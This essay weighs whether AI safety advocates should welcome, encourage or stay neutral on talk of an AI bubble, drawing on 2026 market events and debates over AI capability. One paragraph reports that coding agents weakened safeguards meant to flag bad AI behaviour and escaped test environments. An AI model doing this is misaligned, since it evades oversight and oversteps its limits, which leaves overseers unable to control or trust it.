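# Should AI safety advocates welcome or encourage talk of an AI bubble?

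## The bubble debate and the choice facing AI safety advocates

The AI bubble debate is about whether investors have paid too much for the companies that build artificial intelligence and those that supply the chips and data centers. It matters to people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because investors fund the training of stronger systems, and a collapse in share prices might slow that work. Some of these people hope for a crash. Others think a crash would do little for safety, or that openly hoping for one would do harm.

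### Bubbles and crashes

A bubble is a period when asset prices stand well above what the assets' future profits justify. A share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, so an investor can in principle estimate those profits, discount them for delay and risk, and compare the result with the price. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price P into a fundamental value F and a bubble component B, so that P = F + B. People pay for B because they expect to sell to somebody for more. In the simplest version of the model, B has to grow as fast as the return that investors demand for as long as the bubble survives. Once buyers stop expecting that growth, they have no reason to pay for B.

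Nobody can observe F. For an AI company, it depends on sales of products that do not exist yet, and a small change in the assumed growth rate greatly changes the estimate. An analyst who finds a price too high may have found a bubble, or may just have a poor model of the company. Economists call this the joint-test problem, and it is one reason well-informed people look at the same prices and disagree.

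A crash is a large, fast fall in the prices of AI-related shares and debt, usually followed by less investment. A bubble can deflate slowly instead of ending in a crash. A crash can also happen without a bubble, if a war, a new law or a jump in interest rates wipes out profits that investors had good reason to expect.

### How companies pay for AI

Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending would reach about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Much of the money comes from the profits of the hyperscalers, the very large technology companies that build and rent out data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They earn those profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, so they can keep building even if an AI product loses money. Companies without such profits have to borrow, sell stakes privately to investment funds and other companies,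 or sell shares to the public.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done all of these. It owes $6.2 billion, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it sold shares to the public. It needs the money because leases and other deals commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within 12 months. Alongside its public sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing to AI developers. Wang and Chen count such circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their customers, among the reasons why the valuations of AI developers are hard to trust.

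Falling share prices can cut investment fairly directly. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion for the 1.1 billion new shares it sold to the public at $83 each. At $60, the same shares would have raised $66 billion, less than its computing bill for the next 12 months, and it would have had to sell a larger part of the company to make up the gap. Lenders also watch share prices, and charge more when they doubt that a borrower can raise new money. Ortutay reports that borrowing has already become more expensive for AI companies and that several technology firms have withdrawn plans to go public. When a developer cancels an order for data center chips, it also lowers the chipmaker's profits and, with them, the chipmaker's share price.

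How soon a crash would affect a company depends on how much cash it holds. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through the company's prospectus in October and found $131 billion on hand. Adding the proceeds of the November sales gives nearly $250 billion before fees, more than three times the computing bill for the next year. A crash tomorrow would not force Anthropic to stop building next month, but it could well put the rest of the $900 billion out of reach.

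### Anthropic's share sale and the autumn sell-off

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, reached a record high on October 6, 2026. AI shares then fell for weeks. By November 20, shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 39% since October 6 and Intel's had fallen 50%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*.

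Anthropic went ahead regardless, and on November 18 it priced its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. It sold 980 million shares for $81.34 billion, breaking the IPO record of $75 billion that Elon Musk's SpaceX had set in June. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the final total to $93.5 billion, or $119.5 billion including the private sale to the seven companies (Anthropic, 2026).

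News reports disagree on what this made the company worth. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and Ortutay both give $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while some earlier articles had put it near $1 trillion. The figures differ because they count different shares. The amended prospectus listed about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). At $83 each, those shares and the extra ones Anthropic later sold come to about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), which cites CNBC. It includes shares that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold.

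Anthropic's stock closed its first day, November 19, at $97.17, up 17%. That same day the S&P 500 lost 2%, with 92% of its companies down, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.2%. The next day Anthropic dropped 11% during trading, to around $86. The following week it briefly fell below its offer price, reaching a low of $73.85 according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed the month's losses to worries that interest rates would stay high and that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would regulate AI more strictly.

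Prices then began to recover. The American market had its best week in more than a year in the week ending November 27, as Troise reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Over November as a whole, the S&P 500 still lost 3.11%, the Nasdaq 3.77% and the main index of chipmakers 11.7%, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 in *美股收评*. Anthropic rose almost 16% on the last day of the month, to $106.45. On December 2 it closed at $111.78, and 中国证券报 put its market value at $1.5 trillion in *道指七连涨、美股科技股承压，Anthropic股价创收盘新高* (2026). The reported market value had also been $1.5 trillion two weeks earlier, although the share price had since risen by a third. The December figure fits the narrower count of shares. The stock gained another 8.3% the next day, according to 每日经济新闻 in *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

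The recovery ended that same week, on December 4, when the Nasdaq fell 2.37%, Nvidia fell 7.81%, and the software and cloud company Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) lists two pieces of bad news. Nvidia was about to miss a deadline for its accounts, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, within two points of its level a week before. By the definition above, the share prices of some AI companies have crashed, but the market as a whole has not.

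### Is it a bubble?

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management who used to teach finance at the University of Chicago, said in January that the US stock market was not in an AI bubble. In November he put the chance of a bubble at 70%, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (2026). Lamont looks for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble or that prices will keep climbing, companies issuing new shares, and new money flowing into the market. In January he saw all but the share issuance. He gives that sign special weight because he regards executives as the "smart money", who know their own companies and tend to buy back shares when the price is low and sell them when it is high.

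By Lamont's count, American companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the 12 months to November 12. A year earlier they had been net buyers, by $69 billion. But SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the new total, because his method counts a newly listed company at its full market value rather than the sum it raised. Without SpaceX, net issuance is $192 billion. The seven largest technology companies issued a net $276 billion, which implies that the rest of the market still bought back more shares than it issued. So the change is real, but it is mostly among the companies building data centers. They may be selling because they think their shares are overpriced, or because they need the cash. Asked which, Lamont said he was not sure and that it could be both. He also calls the market overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued". Two of the things that would make him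 certain are a wave of hundreds of smaller IPOs and a successful Anthropic sale, the second of which has arguably happened since he said so.

Gary Gensler, an MIT economist and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has fewer doubts. "It's already a bubble," he told CNN, in remarks that Landymore quotes in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (2026). Gensler argues from history that heavy investment in a new technology at some point levels off and then shrinks, though he is unsure whether a mild recession or something worse will follow. His argument is about spending more than prices, and it gives a reason to expect a downturn someday, but he says he cannot tell when. Central banks have also issued warnings.

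Several large banks still consider the market healthy. Two days before the fall of November 19, Goldman Sachs forecast that company earnings would drive the S&P 500 up 17% to 8,700 by the end of 2027. David Lefkowitz, head of US equities at UBS, expects new highs within months, but says AI revenue will have to grow quickly to keep investors confident. However, the earnings behind this optimism depend on the AI boom. Goldman's own researchers credit AI capital spending with about half of this year's growth in S&P 500 earnings, and think the boom has lifted those earnings 25% above trend. If the spending stopped, shares that look reasonably priced today would turn out to have been expensive.

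Commentators disagree even about whether Anthropic is currently profitable. Ortutay describes it as unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz calls it profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and he attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect of its own rising share price.

Wang and Chen, writing in May, doubt that the question has one answer for the whole industry. They find solid profits at the big chip and cloud companies, but bubble-like prices among private AI developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. Prices did diverge by segment in the autumn, which partly supports their view. James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics remarked that the parts of the AI industry "no longer move as one". But the pattern was nearly the reverse of what Wang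 and Chen might have expected. The profitable chipmakers fell hardest, while Anthropic, one of the developers whose valuations looked fragile in May, was setting records in early December.

### The advocates and their three options

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign, do research or lobby because they think advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction. Research groups such as METR and Redwood Research test AI models for dangerous abilities, or work out how to keep control of a model that acts against its users. They often need AI companies' cooperation. Policy groups press lawmakers for rules such as mandatory testing and accident reporting. The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy. It organized a statement of November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The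 Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Groups such as PauseAI want governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began as a research group, now argues for an international halt. Some people who share these fears run AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, two months before the company raised a record sum to expand. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

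These groups would gain and lose different things in a crash. Less investment is close to the goal of a group that wants a halt. A research group may worry that companies short of cash would cut their safety teams first. For a policy group, much depends on whether a crash would make lawmakers more willing to act or distract them.

An advocate who welcomes a crash, or talk of a bubble, regards it as good news but does not act to bring it about. Such an advocate might say, "If AI shares fell by half next year I would be relieved, because the companies would build fewer data centers." The speaker is predicting that lower share prices would mean less dangerous AI, and judging that this is worth the losses to other people. The speaker is not claiming that there is a bubble, and even someone who thinks a crash very unlikely can welcome one. An advocate can also welcome the talk, because it makes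 the public more skeptical of AI companies, while dreading the crash itself.

To encourage the bubble narrative is to deliberately spread or strengthen the public story that AI investment is a bubble and will burst. An advocate might say, "These companies will never earn back what they are spending, so get your pension out before everyone else does." This carries much more responsibility than welcoming the narrative. A speaker who doesn't believe the claim about profits is deceiving people. The effort makes sense only if advocates' words have some effect, and if they do, the speaker shares responsibility for the people who lose money. Whether a statement counts as encouragement depends on its purpose as well as its wording. Lamont gave his 70% to a reporter as a forecast, but an advocate who repeats the number to frighten investors away from AI is encouraging the narrative.

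Neutrality means taking no side on whether AI is a bubble, while staying free to prepare for a crash. A neutral group might say, "We have no view on AI share prices, but if they collapse, Congress should have a safety bill ready." It can still say that AI is as dangerous as ever, but it gives up an argument that many people already find convincing. Welcoming is an attitude, while encouragement and neutrality are ways of acting in public. An organization therefore cannot both encourage the bubble narrative and stay neutral about it, but an advocate who privately welcomes a crash can work for a neutral organization.

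## Whether AI can be both dangerous and overhyped

Critics can object that advocates contradict themselves if they warn that AI could kill everyone and also predict that AI companies will never earn back what they spend. A technology powerful enough to end civilization should be worth a fortune, the objection goes, so one of the two claims must be wrong. If so, nobody can honestly encourage talk of a bubble while warning of catastrophe. Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, for example, treats the two as a choice. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (2026), he tells readers that rogue technology will not kill them and that a financial bubble is the real threat.

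The objection is persuasive largely because "overhyped" is ambiguous. Strictly, AI is overhyped if people describe it as more capable than it is, and overvalued if investors pay more for it than its profits will justify. But people often use "overhyped" to mean either, and they may be making any of at least five claims: that AI shares cost too much, that AI firms will not capture the value they create, that today's systems do less than their makers claim, that progress will be slow, or that AI will never be very powerful.

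### Five meanings of "overhyped"

People who think AI shares are overpriced are comparing prices with future profits, and they can expect almost anything of the technology itself. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that prices are too high, that investors hold too many AI shares, and that companies are building and borrowing too much. Yet he considers the value of the technology real, as the Chinese site 虎嗅网 explains in *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), and expects the few firms that survive a crash to keep improving it. He also thinks that great technological revolutions tend to produce the largest bubbles, which would make AI's importance a reason to expect one. The view that AI shares are overpriced is compatible with an AI catastrophe at any date.

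AI could also be dangerous even if AI firms fail to capture the value they create. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of language models, has been predicting that failure since August 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that developers all train similar models on similar data, so none has a lasting technical advantage and price wars eat up the profits. In a podcast conversation that 龙 summarized in *“AI空头”思考*, he added that the price of AI output had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within two or three years. Falling prices hurt developers' profits, but they do not make the models safer. A model that helps somebody design a pathogen is just as dangerous if the developer sells it at a loss, and a low price lets more people use it.

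The claim that today's AI systems do less than their makers say concerns only their current capability. It counts against the view that models on sale in December 2026 could seize power, but not against the view that models in 2035 could do so after a good deal of improvement.

Whether slow progress undercuts a prediction of extinction from AI depends on how slow the progress is and when the extinction is supposed to happen. In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post that Marcus quotes in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). If human-level AI arrives around 2060, Hubinger's number is hard to defend, because AI would have to wipe people out long before it could match them. But the same schedule doesn't rebut fears about 2070. An advocate who calls progress slow can't consistently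 predict extinction by 2030, but can predict a crash next year and extinction within 40 years.

Only the claim that AI will never be very powerful rules out a machine takeover ever happening. Someone who believes this can still fear accidents and misuse, but has no reason to fear that AI will outwit humanity. Even Marcus does not make this claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be eventually.

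### An overvalued company with fast progress ahead

An expected-value calculation shows how a company can be overvalued even if AI will probably advance quickly. The following numbers are invented, and they are in today's money, already adjusted for delay and risk.

| Scenario (invented) | Chance | Value of the firm | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, and the firm keeps the profits | 20% | $4 trillion | $0.80 trillion |
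| Fast progress, but rivals compete the profits away | 40% | $0.3 trillion | $0.12 trillion |
| Slow progress | 40% | $0.2 trillion | $0.08 trillion |
| Total | 100% | | $1.00 trillion |

If the firm's shares sell for $1.5 trillion in total, investors are paying 50% too much. Fast progress still has a 60% chance. An advocate who accepts these numbers can call the firm overvalued and still worry seriously about what it will build.

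A bullish investor may agree with the advocate about the technology. If the chance of fast progress stays at 60% but the firm's chance of keeping the profits is one in three instead of 20%, the expected value rises to about $1.5 trillion, and the price is fair.

The example also shows how little people can learn about progress from a crash. Suppose a rival gives away a model as good as the firm's best one, and investors conclude that the $4 trillion scenario is impossible. The other two scenarios are now equally likely, and the firm is worth $0.25 trillion. A price of $1.5 trillion would fall by 83%, but the chance of fast progress would drop only from 60% to 50%. If investors had instead learned that progress was certain to be slow, the firm would have been worth $0.2 trillion, and its share price would have crashed by almost the same amount.

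All this assumes that fast progress might leave the firm with small profits. If the firm were instead worth $4 trillion whenever progress is fast, the original objection would be a good one. With a 60% chance of fast progress, the firm would be worth about $2.5 trillion, and $1.5 trillion would be a bargain. Anyone who still thought it overvalued would have to put the chance of fast progress below about 34%. So people who disagree about whether the two claims are compatible largely disagree about who would profit from fast progress.

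Danger can also reduce a company's value directly, because shareholders collect nothing if AI kills them. If a quarter of the cases in the table's top row ended that way, the expected value would fall from $1 trillion to $0.8 trillion. Governments that took the danger seriously might also restrict what AI companies can sell, as some investors feared in November.

### Does a bubble show that AI is weak?

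*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post from about the end of 2025, argues that a bubble would mean AI is weak. LLMs are large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The post lists signs of a bubble: businesses were earning very little on their AI investments, there was no mass unemployment or surge of new products, models kept making things up, and developers were losing money while spending more and more on computing. According to the post, there would be no bubble if language models were a quick path to human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. So if there is a bubble, they are not, and humanity has more time to prepare.

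The argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful for a reason given in the same post. Generative AI could be "completely transformational" and still be in a bubble, according to the post, if the companies cannot work out how to make money from it. Free models are a few months to a year behind the best ones, so a developer that charges too much will lose customers to anyone who can buy chips and run DeepSeek, a free Chinese model. If such competition can take away the profits from a transformative technology, it could probably take away much of the profit from AGI too.

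The premise could still hold if a company with AGI used it to build a better system, then used that system to build a better one again, until no rival could catch up. Its profits could then be enormous, and today's prices might look low. In that case, a bubble would be evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but not against several companies reaching AGI within months of each other, which is at least as frightening to people who worry about a race.

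The lack of new products or job losses was evidence both that the systems of 2025 could not do most work and that investors had paid too much. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of AI's abilities because of those facts should not lower it again when the same facts cause a crash. They should lower it further only if they learn something new from the crash, for instance that large customers with inside knowledge have stopped buying.

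One commenter on the post objected that most of the economic effects would show up only when AGI was close, because a system that is worse than people at most things replaces few workers. This commenter's best guess was that AGI was about ten years away, which left "plenty of time" for a period of disappointment first. Another commenter thought it very conservative to expect the leading developer to earn $50 billion a year by 2030. OpenAI reached about that level in November 2026 but still disappointed investors, because its valuation required even faster revenue growth.

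### Investments that cannot all succeed

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. He expects AI to change the world soon, but he also expects many investments in it to fail. He points out that investors can't buy a share in "AI being a big deal", only shares in chipmakers, data centers and software firms, each of which needs a particular future to pay off.

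Some of those futures exclude each other. The huge data centers planned in the United Arab Emirates make sense if a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, while smaller national projects make sense if every country insists on having its own. Investors are putting money into both. They are also funding wrappers, the companies that build products on top of the leading models. Wrappers will suffer if the models' developers keep most of the revenue, and will do well only if models become a cheap commodity. As it becomes clear which future is coming, investors will sell whatever depended on the other one, and people will say that the bubble has burst.

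Leicht is right that some AI investments must fail even if AI succeeds, but this alone does not prove that there is a bubble. If exactly one of two companies will win, with equal chances, and the winner will be worth $100 billion, each should sell for $50 billion today. An investor who buys both knows that one will be worthless, but still gets the full $100 billion back. There is a bubble only if the two together cost well over $100 billion, for instance because each has attracted believers who ignore the other. Leicht suspects something like this, and writes of "dumb money", but he does not add up the prices. He also admits that investors might move their money from the losers to other AI companies, which would leave the total unchanged.

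His argument is still enough to answer the charge of inconsistency. It shows that AI's success would not guarantee the success of AI investments, so failed investments would not prove that the technology had failed. Anyone who infers from a bubble that AI is weak would have to show that the investments failed because the technology did.

### Skeptics and the record of 2026

Whether AI is overhyped in the strict sense depends on what it can do, and that has changed quickly. The forum post described the best models as improving "only slowly" outside coding. Marcus said in his podcast conversation that making models bigger had run its course by about 2024. He credits later gains to the software around the models, such as code interpreters, which he traces to an older tradition of AI based on explicit symbols and rules. He may be right about the source of the gains, but they have been large.

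In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI measured how much of its own research its coding agents can do. An agent is a program that carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, but they were also handing over a lot of work. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

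The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that an outside review of Anthropic by the research group METR found the company's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so even the low end is faster than the historical rate. METR thinks that help from AI probably explains most of the acceleration, but it is less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, because it could not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

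The clearest results were in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, lists the year's main events. In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked with Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede call this last proof empty because a proof should give people understanding, and nobody can digest one that fills 250,000 pages. Their complaint is a serious one about mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI is weak, since AI found what generations of mathematicians had looked for.

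The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke at the expense of critics who in 2021 described language models as parrots that string words together by chance.

Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drew opposite lessons from the proof. Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. The work relied on months of guidance from a gifted mathematician and on Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Business, biology and robotics have nothing like Lean. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), thinks the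 same methods should work for anything that can be tested, including making AI better at making AI.

They agree that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer. They disagree about how much of the world is like that, and especially about whether AI research is. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The company's researchers still complain about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

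Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. A salesman who promises that a jagged model can run a company's accounts may be exaggerating badly, while a mathematician who thought it would need another decade to prove the Riemann hypothesis was underestimating it. So an advocate can still say that AI companies oversell their products. But as of December 2026, capabilities have not stalled, and an advocate who says they have in order to strengthen the bubble narrative is spreading a falsehood.

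Anthropic's shares hardly changed in after-hours trading after the proof. Marcus quotes Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind as saying that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does not immediately widen Anthropic's profit margins. The episode is a clear example of how AI can become more capable without making its developer more profitable.

### Danger from systems that are not very capable

The danger discussed so far comes from very powerful AI. Less capable AI could also cause a disaster if people put unreliable systems in charge of important things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes a dangerous mistake only once in a million tasks. If companies use it for 100 million tasks a day, it will make 100 dangerous mistakes a day, some of them in hospitals and power grids.

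Exaggerated claims about AI can be dangerous because they lead people to trust it too much. A hospital that believes a salesman's promises about an AI agent will check the agent's work less often than it should. If today's systems do less than their makers claim, that is a reason for concern, even though it may seem reassuring. This danger already exists, so slow progress in AI would not prevent it.

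Marcus thinks AI is both dangerous and overhyped. In September he said he thought the chance of extinction was low and the chance of dystopia high, and he takes seriously the risk of catastrophe from pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the machines are "too unreliable" and that people are giving them too much power anyway. In October he told Fox Business that AI will lead to deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. The same month, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he demanded that the government withdraw such agents like cars with defective brakes. On November 16, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he declared the current AI bubble more or less finished. Anthropic's record share sale three days later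 makes that look premature, and he had admitted shortly before that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He believes that the shares are overpriced, that the firms have no lasting advantage, that the systems do less than people claim, and that they could cause a catastrophe. All four could be true even if he got the timing wrong.

Other incidents that autumn are hard to count for either side. OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging bad AI behavior, and California sued the company in November over at least 80 cases in which agents had escaped from test environments. An agent that does this is certainly unreliable, but it must also be fairly skilled with computers.

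Marcus's argument that unreliable AI is dangerous supports bans on careless use and rules about testing, but gives little support to the belief that AI will end the human race. Although accidents could kill a great many people, it is hard to see how a series of them would kill everyone, and Marcus himself thinks humans are too diverse, spread out and resilient for that. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, goes further and treats unreliability as a protection, because a takeover would require an AI system to carry out a long plan without blundering, which current agents cannot do reliably. He expects agents eventually to do dependably what they can now do only some of the time, and worries more about how people will rebuild their work around AI to make that happen. The belief that AI will cause extinction therefore still depends on much more capable systems arriving at some point.

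### How the two claims sound together

A public message has to be easy to understand as well as consistent. Someone who hears that AI is overhyped, and a minute later that it could kill them, is unlikely to ask which of five meanings the speaker had in mind. Marcus has been explaining himself for years, and in September he still added an aside "for those who like to misinterpret my words". Aaronson updated his post because many readers missed the joke in the title and scolded him for belittling the machines that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

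Leicht thinks that policymakers are no more patient. After GPT-5 came out, they asked him and his colleagues whether the model was a flop and what that meant for AI as a whole. He imagines an expert responding to a crash with "No, dear policymaker, you misunderstand", then explaining that the earlier prediction was about a technical trend, not share prices. The expert may be right, but Leicht thinks it is a mistake to keep saying so in public. It sounds pedantic, it reminds people of the expert's bolder past claims, and skeptics will quote the careful version as another sign of collapse. He bases this on his own dealings with policymakers and has no survey to support it.

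An advocate can help a little by avoiding the word "overhyped" and stating a specific claim and date instead: "I think investors are paying too much for these companies, and I think the technology could be extremely dangerous by 2035, whoever makes money from it." The two claims are consistent, but the sentence is long, and a journalist who has room only for the first half will make the speaker sound like McNamee.

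## The case for welcoming a crash

Some advocates would welcome a crash in AI shares because they think it would slow AI development and delay dangerous systems. Others would welcome one because they think it would weaken AI companies politically, so that governments could restrict them. Either effect could happen without the other. For example, a crash could slow research without changing any laws.

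Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training program AI Safety Camp and posts online under his first name, has made the political argument at the greatest length. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), he called preparing for a crash "our best bet". His readers raised many of the main objections to both arguments.

### The argument from slower progress

The argument that a crash would help by slowing AI has four premises:

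1. A crash would make companies spend much less on AI.
2. If they spent less, they would have less computing power and fewer researchers.
3. With less of both, they would build dangerous systems later.
4. A later arrival would make a catastrophe less likely.

Estimates of the delay are rough. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that a 50% fall in AI share prices might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Todd was warning advocates about a crash, and companies then spent far less on AI than they do now. *Bubble bubble toil and trouble*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, put a 25% chance on a lasting 20% fall in the Nasdaq within a few years, but expected it to slow AI only slightly. One commenter could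 not see how the effect could be so small, since developers depend on raising huge sums to build data centers and pay people to produce training data. Another replied that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

### Would companies spend less?

Share prices can fall a long way while spending on AI continues. Nvidia's shares fell about 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT. But investors were worried mainly about interest rates and weak sales of gaming chips, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when they lose faith in AI.

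The autumn of 2026 is a better test, because investors did doubt that AI spending could last. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and the close on November 20. That is more than the 39% Lichtenberg reported, because the shares fell another 14% on November 20. Yet Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027, citing runaway demand for its chips. Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that a week earlier analysts had begun to trim their forecasts for AI construction, but companies that rent out chips still had customers lined up for years. With a queue that long, some customers can drop out without leaving any chips idle.

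By early December the sell-off seemed to be affecting investment plans, though very unevenly. Neoclouds are firms, such as CoreWeave, that specialize in renting out AI computing. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of their total spending for 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). The analysts cited harder borrowing, infrastructure bottlenecks and growing worry about data center expansion. They cut their forecast by 11% for Microsoft and by only 2% for Amazon.

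The neoclouds' cut is large, at about $129 billion a year. But in October the research firm TrendForce expected nine of the largest cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Mitchell Porter had predicted something like this in a 2025 reply to Remmelt. He wrote that Google has "oceans of money" and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich patrons in Microsoft and Amazon.

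The companies funding AI are less financially comfortable than they were. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology giants were on course to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which was reducing their cash flow. Todd has since noted that borrowing now funds more of the construction than when he made his estimate. A crash today would probably cut spending more than one in 2024 would have, with the largest cuts at companies that depend on lenders.

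Companies would also keep much of the money after a crash. Anthropic keeps what it raised in November however far its shares fall, because investors can sell their shares to somebody else but cannot ask the company for a refund. Promised money is less secure, because venture investors often pay in installments and can change their minds before paying the rest, as a commenter called eggsyntax pointed out to Remmelt.

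Knight Lee, another commenter, put a 50% chance on spending on AI research falling to half its April 2025 level before companies build AGI. TrendForce's figure for 2026 is 106% above 2025, and if research spending has grown at a similar rate, it would now have to fall by about three-quarters to get that low.

### Would they have less computing power?

Spending on data centers adds to the computing power that already exists, so if companies spent half as much next year as this year, they would probably still end the year with more chips than they started with. They would also keep opening data centers ordered before the crash, and the largest sites take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the developer Crusoe planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, and that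 Meta's Hyperion site was expected to take four or five years.

Some people expect a vicious circle, which the delay between spending cuts and slower progress could interrupt. Polar, a commenter on Remmelt's post, describes one in which models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, and developers cut costs, so models improve even less. A reader of Todd's made a similar argument but gave up part of it when Todd replied that a cut in spending might take a couple of years to slow progress. By then, new advances might have brought the investors back.

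A crash could make computing cheaper for the companies that survive it. Vladimir Nesov, also replying to Remmelt, pointed out that a developer can cut its research budget at short notice, but the owner of a data center needs years of customers to earn back the cost. Owners will therefore cut prices if demand falls. If a developer's budget and the rent for chips both fall by half, the developer can train as large a model as before. Nesov thought a slowdown might be "a wash" for AI companies and mostly hurt the cloud firms.

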